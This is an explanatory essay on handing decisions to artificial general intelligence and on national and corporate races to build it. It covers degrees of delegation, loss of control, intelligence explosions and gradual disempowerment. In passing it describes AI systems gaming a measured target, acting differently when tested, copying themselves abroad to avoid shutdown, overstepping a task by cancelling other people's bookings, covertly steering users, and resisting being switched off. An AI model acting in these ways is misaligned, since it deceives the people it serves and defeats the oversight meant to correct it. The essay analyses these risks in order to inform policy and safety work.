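# Handing decisions to artificial general intelligence, and the race to build it first

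## What would be handed over, and what the race is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as the most competent people across all or nearly all kinds of thinking work, and can pursue long tasks by itself. An AGI could, for instance, run a drug company's research for a year, picking the diseases, designing the trials and writing the submissions to regulators as skillfully as the best people in each of those jobs. It could also make decisions that executives, judges, generals and ministers make now. People disagree about whether it should, and about whether anyone should hurry to build it, since many who want their own country or company to build it first accept that the technology carries serious risks.

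Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), defines it as AI that matches the most competent humans in every domain of thought, from mathematics to literature. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to match them in most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes AGI much more loosely as "a system that can solve human-level problems". A company using OpenAI's description can announce AGI well before any system meets the strictest definition.

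Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly all thinking work. While an AGI might match the best chip designer alive, a superintelligence might design in an afternoon what the whole chip industry could not produce in a decade. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could be as far beyond us as we are beyond frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have fallen quickly in recent years.

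Some people say that AGI is already here, and the events of autumn 2026 gave them more to cite. In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it claimed meaningfully approximates AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Axios reported the launch under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach the "High" level on the company's own scale for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. Also in November, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating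 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, summarising the same assessment, wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The best human researchers can do this thinking work, so the systems METR examined fall short of AGI in the strict sense. How far short is hard to say, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR staff, reported this difficulty later in November.

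### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or institution made before, with or without the power to overrule it. It comes in degrees. Take a central bank whose committee meets eight times a year to set the interest rate. The bank could bring an AI system into that decision in five ways, each of which gives up more than the one before:

1. Advice. The system forecasts inflation and sets out the arguments for each option. The committee debates and votes as it always did.
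2. A proposal that people approve. The system recommends a rise of a quarter of a percentage point, and the rate stays where it is until a majority votes for the change.
3. Action that people can veto. The system announces a rise that takes effect at noon on Thursday unless a majority votes to stop it.
4. Action without review. The system changes the rate whenever its forecasts warrant, perhaps every hour. The committee reads a report at the end of the year and could still vote to take the decision back.
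5. Authority that nobody can withdraw in practice. The law still gives the committee its power, but the economists who could run the old process have left, lenders have written their contracts around hourly changes, and a rumour of a return to human votes would set off a panic in the bond market.

If a committee is too divided or distracted to act, the rate stays the same when changes need its approval, but a proposed change goes ahead when the committee only has a veto. A veto is also useful only to the extent that people have the time and knowledge to use it, so a committee with ten minutes and no forecasts of its own has very little real control.

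The formal arrangement can differ from what happens in practice. Suppose the committee has approved two hundred proposals in a row and no longer employs anyone able to check them. The law still requires its approval, but proposals now take effect without review. Rendall and colleagues worry about the military version of this, in which commanders who do not see the limits of an AI system's judgement come to rely on it too heavily, including in a crisis.

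Handover is delegation so broad, or so hard to reverse, that people no longer decide the outcome in practice. Authority that nobody can withdraw always qualifies. Letting a system act without review may also qualify if it covers enough decisions. Setting hourly interest rates this way is narrow, but setting interest rates, taxes and public spending this way would leave an elected government with little to do. Handover can happen without a vote. In the example, the bank reached the last step because staff retired and lenders adapted, and nobody on the committee chose it.

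It also matters whether the bank lets the system choose the inflation target as well as the interest rate. The legislature can still choose the target if the system only sets the rate to keep inflation at, say, 2%. But a system that also chooses the target is making a political decision about how to weigh savers' interests against borrowers', even if its formal role is only to make proposals.

### Alignment and loss of control

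How far down this list it is wise to go depends partly on alignment, meaning whether an AI system acts as its developers or users intend. The bank's legislature intends prices to be stable, but a system trained on the published inflation figure might learn to time its moves so that prices dip in the week when statisticians collect them. This can happen, Rendall and colleagues explain, because developers reward a model for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a model does but mostly not why, and many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training. Current models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A long run of sensible rate decisions by an AI system is therefore weaker evidence of its aims than the same record would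 be for a human governor.

Alignment in this sense means obeying someone's intention, whether or not that intention is good. For example, an AGI that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents is aligned with the dictator.

Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It is active if the systems undermine oversight, as when the bank's system learns of a vote to switch it off and copies itself to computers abroad. It is passive if people simply stopped overseeing the systems, as in the last step of the bank's story. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passive loss of control can happen without any misaligned system. Every model could do what its user asked while competition led people to rely on AI for one thing after another, until human wishes no longer determined the overall outcome. Better alignment techniques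 would help a good deal with active loss of control but much less with the passive kind.

### What there is to win

People who urge a race to build AGI fear conquest by the winner, a fear that competition over a technology often doesn't raise. Their argument depends on two further ideas.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Suppose a model needs twelve months to find a much better way of training models, its successor needs six months to find the next improvement, and the time keeps halving. The first five improvements arrive after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months, and all later ones arrive within two years of the start. A follower that starts six months later and improves at the same pace will have made only one improvement when the leader makes its fifth. Real research is less regular, and if improvements become harder to find faster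 than the models become better at finding them, the intervals lengthen and the follower has a chance to catch up. But the example shows why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about a lead of a few months. Rendall and colleagues add that the feedback could extend beyond software, because AI could also improve the chips it runs on and the factories that make them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, described it in terms of "complete world domination". A country would have such an advantage if its AI could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher before they fired, because its rivals would lose the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects them. Whether even a superintelligence could do this is disputed.

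A race to AGI is AI development driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before a rival. On the account that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give, the view that a country ought to race rests on four assumptions:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Controlling AGI while rivals do not have it confers a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
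- Somebody else is racing already, or probably will.

A government that accepts all four assumptions has reason to avoid any rule that slows its own developers and to slow its rivals' developers where it can. Without the second assumption, the race has no finish line. The two philosophers observe that countries often compete over economic growth but are not in a GDP race, because there is no point at which any country has won.

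Because the definition depends on motive, a burst of activity does not prove that a race to AGI is under way. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race speeds up", 2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counted twelve major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. Firms that weren't trying to build AGI might release products at that rate to keep their customers.

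Competition between companies is milder than competition between states in one respect. Companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and the runner-up usually still has a business, whereas a state that comes second may fear for its independence. The lead among companies also changes hands. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model ability that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. One national law can slow every developer in a country at once, so that none falls behind the others by obeying. Sovereign states have no such lawmaker above them, and Rendall and colleagues see this as the reason a race to the bottom on safety is harder to stop between states.

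In practice the two kinds of competition mix. A company with AGI might hold a decisive strategic advantage, which gives its government a reason to take an interest. Companies also cite the rivalry between states when they argue against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which opposed limits on training with copyrighted material because it said they would hurt the United States in its competition with China. American policy documents now refer to winning a race, though it is doubtful that China is in the same race.

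### Hostile rivals and careless rivals

"What if they get there first?" can express two different fears. One is that a hostile rival will build an AGI that works and turn it on others. The other is that a rival that is careless, or does not understand what it is building, will lose control of its AGI, which would then harm everyone, including the rival.

People may fear a rival in the race to AGI because it is careless or because it is hostile, and these fears have different remedies. If the rival obtained a perfect method of alignment and used it, anyone who feared its carelessness could relax, but anyone who feared its hostility should be more afraid, since its AGI would now reliably carry out its orders. If the rival turned out to be a trusted ally, the fear of hostility would mostly go away, but the fear of carelessness would remain.

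The number of developers matters more when the risk is carelessness. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to determine the outcome when any one member can act alone. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%, even if none of them wishes anyone harm.

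A government facing a hostile rival has reason to stay ahead, withhold advanced chips, protect its developers from espionage and threaten retaliation. If the rival is careless instead, the government has reason to share safety research, agree on common tests and ease the time pressure on the rival. Some of these measures conflict. Rendall and colleagues favour joint safety research because it raises the chance that whoever deploys superintelligence first will know how to align it, but a government that mainly feared hostility would count that as a drawback. Speeding up to beat a hostile rival also pushes a careless one to skip more checks.

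Winning the race also protects less against a careless rival than against a hostile one. If the careless rival finishes a misaligned system six months after the winner, winning has only delayed the danger. The winner gains real safety only if it can use those months to stop the rival, teach it, or build defences against the system it is about to release.

### How a race encourages delegation

Racing to build AGI and delegating decisions to it can each occur without the other. A government could race to AGI and then use it only for advice, while a developer without rivals might delegate a great deal because the system made better decisions than its staff. During a race, however, every hour that people spend deciding sets them back against their rivals.

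Waiting for human approval also slows developers' own research. Building a new model involves choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results, and a company can place AI at any of the bank's five steps for each of these. OpenAI told Axios that other models had a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people at Anthropic still control the process and use AI mostly as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

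Faster research means new models arrive at shorter intervals, with less time to examine each one, so developers may delegate the examining to AI too. This need not be reckless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and that Google DeepMind's approach to safety foresees AI that improves human oversight or even replaces the need for it. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, the developer loses nothing by going fast. But somebody still has to judge whether the AI's safety research is any good, and a hurried developer has the least time for that.

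Rivalry also restricts what outsiders can find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because publication risked giving others a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave the public with less evidence for deciding how much to entrust to such systems.

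Institutions that build no AI at all can feel the same pressure. If investment funds let AI systems trade within seconds of each economic release, a committee that meets eight times a year will always respond after the market has moved. It might give up its vote and keep only a veto, without ever concluding that the machine had better judgement. The pressure on armed forces is harsher. Rendall and colleagues expect military AI to shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and they think a weaker state losing ground to its rivals might be tempted to automate even the launch of nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't do this. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch that predates modern AI.

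## The case for giving substantial decisions to AGI

Institutions might hand decisions to AI only because their rivals have. But some people see good reason to do it even without rivals, because an AGI would often decide better than we do.

The argument starts from everyday delegation, such as patients letting surgeons decide where to cut and savers letting fund managers pick their shares. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes delegation to people with more skill or knowledge as fundamental to a society's success, because it lets members achieve goals beyond their own abilities. If an AGI knew more than the surgeon or the fund manager, the same reasoning would favour delegating to the AGI.

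An AI system doesn't have to share all your aims for you to benefit from delegating to it. Similarly, a financial adviser who charges 1% of your savings each year, but earns you 3% more than you would have earned alone, leaves you better off. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that it can be rational to delegate a particular kind of problem even to a moderately misaligned system if its greater accuracy or reach brings large enough gains. On the paper's analysis, letting a system decide everything would require "total trust", meaning that you defer completely to its expectations, even if its values were identical to yours. If there is a single subject on which you would rightly trust yourself over the system, such as what your mother would have wanted at her funeral, you don't have total trust. Delegation is therefore easier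 to defend for particular kinds of decision than for all decisions, though those particular kinds may be very important.

### Judgement, speed and consistency

An office that hears appeals from people refused a disability benefit might have 40,000 files waiting and an official with twenty minutes for each. An AGI could read every file in full, compare it with every earlier ruling and clear the backlog in a day. An appellant who wins after fourteen months has gone without the money all that time, so faster decisions would be valuable even if they were no better. Every appellant would also get a careful reading of the whole file, which now often takes a good lawyer to secure.

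An AGI could also be more consistent. Two officials may decide the same appeal differently, and one official may decide it differently on a Monday morning than on a Friday afternoon. The office could test an AGI for bias by running the same file twice with only the appellant's name changed, which is hard to do with an official who remembers the file. But if a consistent system applies a mistaken standard, it applies it to all 40,000 people.

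Some decisions require loyalty to another person's wishes more than cleverness. Relatives who choose treatment for a patient who can no longer speak should follow what the patient wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores using an AI agent as the patient's proxy, reports that human proxies often reinterpret or override those wishes under stress or conflict. An AI agent might follow them more closely because it would not be grieving or stand to inherit. Research on AI proxies is at an early stage, and it's debatable whether wishes written down in good health should always be followed.

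People who favour delegation can also question the usual compromise of having a human review the AI's decisions. *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a paper on AI support for the academics who oversee peer review, describes some studies in which working with AI improved decisions under time pressure, and others which found that in high-stakes settings a person and an AI together can do worse than either would alone. If a reviewer overrules more correct decisions than incorrect ones, her review makes the decisions less accurate. There may still be good reasons to keep her, such as catching rare disasters or a belief that people have a right to a human decision.

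### Crises and agreements between states

The possible benefits are larger in international politics. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race to AGI, but they accept that AGI might suffer less from the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions, and so might lead to fewer conflicts caused by misperception. They cite, among others, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the effects of an intelligence explosion. Suppose a radar station reports one incoming missile at three in the morning. A frightened president with eight minutes to respond may interpret the report to fit what he already expects. An AGI could compare the report with satellite images, the radar's past faults and a year of the rival's troop movements, and fear of looking weak need not affect its judgment.

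The political scientist Sarah Kreps calls AGI "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Better prediction can help both sides, because a state that correctly predicts that its rival won't attack has less reason to strike first. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that fierce competition is leading developers to cut corners. If he is right, AGI may be less reliable than Kreps envisions.

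Other scholars doubt that AI would act wisely in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, who argues that AI's reliance on pattern recognition makes it ill-suited to tasks that need empathy and a grasp of context. He thinks an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. His objection is strongest against systems that fall short of AGI, since an AGI in the strict sense would understand people as well as the best diplomats do. James Johnson, who wrote *AI and the Bomb*, argues that AI that learns partly from human data will carry over the biases of the states and designers behind it, a problem that greater ability might not fix.

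AGI could also help states keep agreements. Rendall and colleagues mention monitoring arms control, which requires little delegation. A system could study satellite images and shipping records continuously and leave governments to decide how to respond to a violation. It might also inspect a weapons plant and report only whether the owner had broken the treaty, without revealing the plant's other secrets.

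Binding commitments would require much more delegation. A government can promise never to attack its neighbour, but the next government can break the promise, and the neighbour knows this. The promise would be more believable if the government gave the decision to an AI system that would refuse to attack, and the neighbour could verify that it would refuse. Rendall and colleagues, who cite Bostrom among others for the idea, point out that a state could also make its threats binding this way, which would create opportunities for coercion as well as cooperation.

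The neighbour would have to be able to predict what the system will do, which developers cannot yet do reliably for their own models. The government would also have to be unable to take the decision back, because a promise it can cancel next week is not binding. But the power to take the decision back is one of the best protections against a faulty system, and a government that binds itself this way gives up that protection to gain credibility.

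### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

People might get many of these benefits without handing over very much. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three types of AI by how much they do on their own. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them, and each could have a place in the benefits system:

- An oracle only answers questions. The appeals office asks it whether a refusal was lawful, and an official decides what to do.
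- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. The office tells it to decide this month's appeals.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range goals. The legislature tells it to support people who cannot work, and it designs the benefit, hears the appeals and changes the rules when it sees fit.

Bostrom thinks the safety ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns is less obvious than it seems, even though the oracle looks safest. Oracles and genies make everyone else depend on whoever controls them. Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on the guide, imagined a Stalin or a Kim Jong-un in charge of one, and saw a reason to want an AI that could refuse a genocidal command. This is a good argument for giving an AGI some authority of its own, but a weaker one for a sovereign, because a system can have the power to refuse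 orders without the power to act on its own initiative.

The types also overlap, since each can more or less do what the others do. If an official asks an oracle "what should I do next?" and always follows the answer, the oracle is in effect making the official's decisions. Advice can also steer people who think they are deciding for themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people whose AI agent was covertly assigned to favour an option chose that option 86% of the time.

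Limiting an AGI to small tasks may be a reasonable middle course. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a reference page on AI alignment, describes a system that takes orders of limited scope and can fulfil each one with bounded effort and resources. It can ask its user about an ambiguous order if it notices the ambiguity. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions an agent that got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

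Bostrom suggests that a genie could preview its plan before acting, which would probably have saved the other gym members' places. But a preview is much less useful if the system misunderstands what people value and hasn't detected the mistake. The reading group's guide observes that the system would have to summarize a long, complicated plan, and it couldn't identify which details its user would object to.

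### What competent delegation requires

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out what it takes to delegate well. The paper, by three Google DeepMind researchers, is mainly about AI agents that pass tasks to one another and to people, but its requirements also make sense for a government office.

The office must first choose the right task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties of tasks, four of which seem especially relevant to public decisions: how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone can check the result, and how far success is a matter of preference. They propose that a delegator hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise split it into smaller tasks until that is possible. The appeals office could split "is she entitled to the benefit?" into whether her form arrived on time,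 whether her stated income matches her tax record, and whether her pain prevents her from working. A clerk can check the date and the income in minutes. The judgement about pain stays hard to check however finely the office divides it, so an official would keep it under this rule.

This rule would exclude many of the decisions where people most want an AGI's judgement. For example, economists still argue about interest rate decisions from decades ago. Tomašev and colleagues say that delegating hard-to-verify tasks requires either a highly trustworthy delegate or expensive human oversight.

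The next step is to limit the system's authority. Tomašev and colleagues would start an untested system with a cap on the value of each transaction and compulsory oversight, and relax both as it earns a good reputation. The office might let the system grant appeals worth up to £500 but require it to pass every refusal to an official. A reputation can mislead, because a system can build a good one by accepting only easy work. Tomašev and colleagues also want access to sensitive systems to expire when the task ends, and an automatic "circuit breaker" to cancel access earlier if monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. If the system gives part of its job to another system, it should pass on only the access that part needs.

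Some decisions might be off limits to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says that even at the companies building the most advanced AI, it is unclear which decisions people will always make. The paper asks for a standard that would reveal any decision an AI agent made that its company had reserved for humans.

Somebody must then check the work. The office could inspect results itself or pay an outside auditor. Tomašev and colleagues add two technical methods. One is a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly on the data it received, though this doesn't show that it was the right program to run. The other is to ask several AI agents for an answer and reward those that agree with the majority, but if they are all copies of one model, they may agree on the same mistake. For long or critical tasks, it helps to monitor how the system works as well as what it produces, though a model's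 written reasoning doesn't always match what is happening inside it.

If the system asks officials to confirm every small step, they will eventually get tired and click "approve" without reading. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want routine cases to go through smoothly and the system to require a written justification from the official when a case is uncertain or unusual.

Finally, the office has to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. This gets difficult when one system hands part of a task to a second, which hands part of it to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. An AI agent has no savings to pay compensation with, so in practice a company, an insurer or a deposit would have to back its liability. Tomašev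 and colleagues also warn against the "moral crumple zone", where an organisation includes a person in the process to take the blame for results she can't control. An official who signs off 2,000 appeals a day would be in that position.

### A worked example

The following example is constructed, and its numbers come from no real system. Suppose that over 1,000 appeals an official makes 50 mistakes and an AI system makes 10, and that each mistake costs 1 unit. Delegating all 1,000 saves 40 units. But suppose also that with probability *p* the system has a hidden fault, which one day stops payments to 100,000 people who are entitled to them, at a cost of 100,000 units. The expected loss from the fault is 100,000 × *p*, so delegation pays only if

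100,000 × *p* < 40, which means *p* < 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

Even a 1% chance of a fault would mean an expected loss of 1,000 units, 25 times the saving. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the general danger that AI decision-makers may seem better than people on average but still sometimes make much worse decisions. They expect simple cost-benefit comparisons to push institutions towards AI anyway. A comparison that counts the 50 mistakes and the 10 but leaves out the hidden fault would have this effect.

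The office can change the result in several ways:

| Arrangement | Saving per 1,000 appeals | Loss if the fault exists | Delegation pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 40 | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| The system makes no ordinary mistakes | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| The system can stop at most 1,000 payments before officials must confirm more | 40 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Officials spend 30 units on checks and halt the fault after a tenth of the damage | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

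Making the system's ordinary decisions perfect hardly changes the threshold, but capping the damage raises it a hundredfold. Checks that let officials stop the fault early are worth having even if they use up three quarters of the saving.

Without safeguards, it would be very hard to show that *p* is low enough. If the fault had an independent chance of appearing in each batch of 1,000 appeals, the office would need about 7,500 batches without a disaster, or 7.5 million appeals, to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.04% per batch. Even that might not be enough, because a fault that appears only in a recession, when claims suddenly double, could stay hidden through any number of appeals in good years.

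The example is biased against the system because it leaves out the disasters people cause. If the officials had a 1% chance of making the same catastrophic error, delegation would be the better choice whenever *p* was below 1.04%. This matters most where human judgement is already dangerous, as in a nuclear crisis, where the system should be compared with a frightened president who has eight minutes to decide.

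The case for delegation holds if the system makes better decisions on average, if something limits the damage in the worst case, and if people can take the authority back. The appeals office could meet all three conditions. It could compare the system's decisions with those of experienced officials, cap the number of payments the system can stop, and keep enough trained staff to hear appeals themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that AI could do, so that they remain able to judge its work. Bernardi and colleagues propose keeping AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. They would also let government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles.

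The case for giving substantial decisions to AGI does not extend to sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, even if the system had better judgement than any president, because nothing limits the damage from a mistaken launch and nobody can reverse the decision once the missiles have left. An AGI could still tell the president that a radar report of an attack is probably false.

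## The case for keeping decisions with people

The case for delegation assumes that people can take their authority back if something goes wrong. Many who want to keep decisions with people expect that ability to fade, and fastest where delegation goes well. They can accept that an AGI would often decide better than we do, but they think this makes the problem worse, because few people bother to supervise a system that is nearly always right.

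### How authority erodes step by step

Imagine a supermarket chain whose twenty buyers decide how much of each product to order. The chain gives this job to an AI system, and the buyers check each order before it goes out. Their authority could then disappear in six steps:

1. The system performs well. Shelves are fuller and the chain throws away less food.
2. The checks find nothing. The buyers correct forty orders in the first year, two in the second and none in the third.
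3. The chain cuts the checks to save time and money. Three buyers stay on to look at a sample of orders.
4. Competitors do the same and lower their prices. A chain that kept all twenty buyers would now have to charge more.
5. Human skill declines. The people who could tell a good order from a bad one retire, and nobody trains for a job that is disappearing.
6. Withdrawal becomes too costly. Suppliers have rebuilt their warehouses around orders that change every few minutes, which no team of buyers could produce.

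*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), describes how people might begin to hand decisions to AI. They check the system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without having to correct it, they drop the checks to be more efficient. They then give it vaguer tasks. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail finds it easier to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. To carry out these open-ended tasks, the system may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

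In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) concentrate on the later steps in handing decisions to AI. They compare AI to the power grid, which we could not switch off without immense harm. Armed forces would also struggle to give up AI, because they would be outmatched without it. They argue that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without any AI system having to seize it.

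Some invented numbers show why the last step matters. Suppose returning to human buyers would cost the supermarket chain £1 million in the first year, when all twenty still work there, and £200 million in the tenth, when it would have to train new ones and rebuild its contracts. In the first year, the chain should withdraw the system over any fault that would cost more than £1 million. In the tenth, keeping the system is cheaper even if a fault costs £150 million. The chain can still switch the system off, but it has a financial reason to do so only if a fault would cost more than £200 million.

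The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the same process from a chief executive's point of view. He imagines that everyone else in her company works a hundred times faster than she does. During a one-hour meeting, each of her staff would do two and a half weeks of work. She might like the results, but she would understand little of how her staff achieved them, and their advice would repeatedly prove good. Aguirre asks at what point her job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

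None of the six steps is inevitable. Airline pilots use autopilots, yet they keep their skills because regulators make them practise in simulators. The practice costs money, but the rule applies to every airline, so none loses business to a rival that skips it. Without such a rule, a company that foresees the danger may still be unable to afford the precautions.

Relying on an AGI could leave people with less protection than they have now when they rely on experts and institutions they can't check. Few patients could judge a surgeon's technique, and hardly anyone could run a power station. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an analysis by Gans, who treats the control of AI as a version of the problem of hiring someone whose goals differ from yours. One of Gans's conditions for a control problem is that the AI has more power than the person who switches it on. A surgeon has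 more skill than her patient but not more power, because the patient can sue her or choose someone else, and other surgeons can judge her work. If only another AI system can judge an AGI's work, much of that protection is lost. Bernardi and colleagues expect growing reliance on AI auditors for this reason.

Competition also works differently in the two cases. It gives surgeons who want patients a reason to be trustworthy, but it gives supermarkets a reason to trust their ordering systems a little more than they would like.

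### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single organisations to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed human labour and thought to function. They think this dependence does more than deliberate action to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

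Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people moved into more complex ones. If AI did the complex ones too, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

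States also need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need drove states to become more inclusive and responsive. Their main example of a state without this need is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated police force would remove that limit.

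The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. Once AI systems write and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines pass it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

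In the milder version, people might grow richer while losing their say in where the economy and the state are going. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. This is a detailed account of passive loss of control, since neither version requires an AI system to seize power or even disobey.

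The obvious remedies tend to recreate the problem in another form. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. It could protect people from manipulative AI content, but only by gaining more power over what they read. People could also own shares in AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

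It is hard to establish how much a state's good behaviour depends on needing its people. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it was already a democracy, and its people kept working and paying taxes. Many countries treat pensioners generously although they have stopped working. But pensioners live among workers who are their children and expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which almost nobody was needed. No society has tried that, and the historical evidence on both sides is indirect.

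Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the driver of events and leave out the people who would fight back. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protest movements and sudden changes of opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He doesn't expect a calm outcome, and thinks the mere anticipation of AGI could set off major social conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

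This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would get weaker as it became more necessary. A strike by dockers can stop a port if they do nine tenths of the work, but it would only be a nuisance if AI did that share. People would therefore have to resist early, when AI's benefits are obvious and its harm is still mostly a forecast.

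People might also not notice in time that they are losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first fall behind teams of humans and AI assistants, whose work may drift away from human values even though a person is still involved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces might go undetected until people have ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision and the complexity of new laws, which Jedlička's protesters could then cite as evidence.

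*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The evidence about wages and rentier states bears mostly on the first condition. Whether the second would follow depends a good deal on how a government equipped with AGI could treat its opponents.

### If the systems have aims of their own

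The arguments so far apply even to systems that do exactly what their users intend. Misalignment would make matters worse, because a system with other aims might resist when people tried to take a decision back. Aguirre sees two reasons to expect this. First, developers can train a system to behave well but have no method for making it care about people. A psychopath, similarly, may know what others consider right but act on it only when it suits him. Second, nearly any goal gives a capable agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Companies that pursue only profit often end up seeking political influence for similar reasons.

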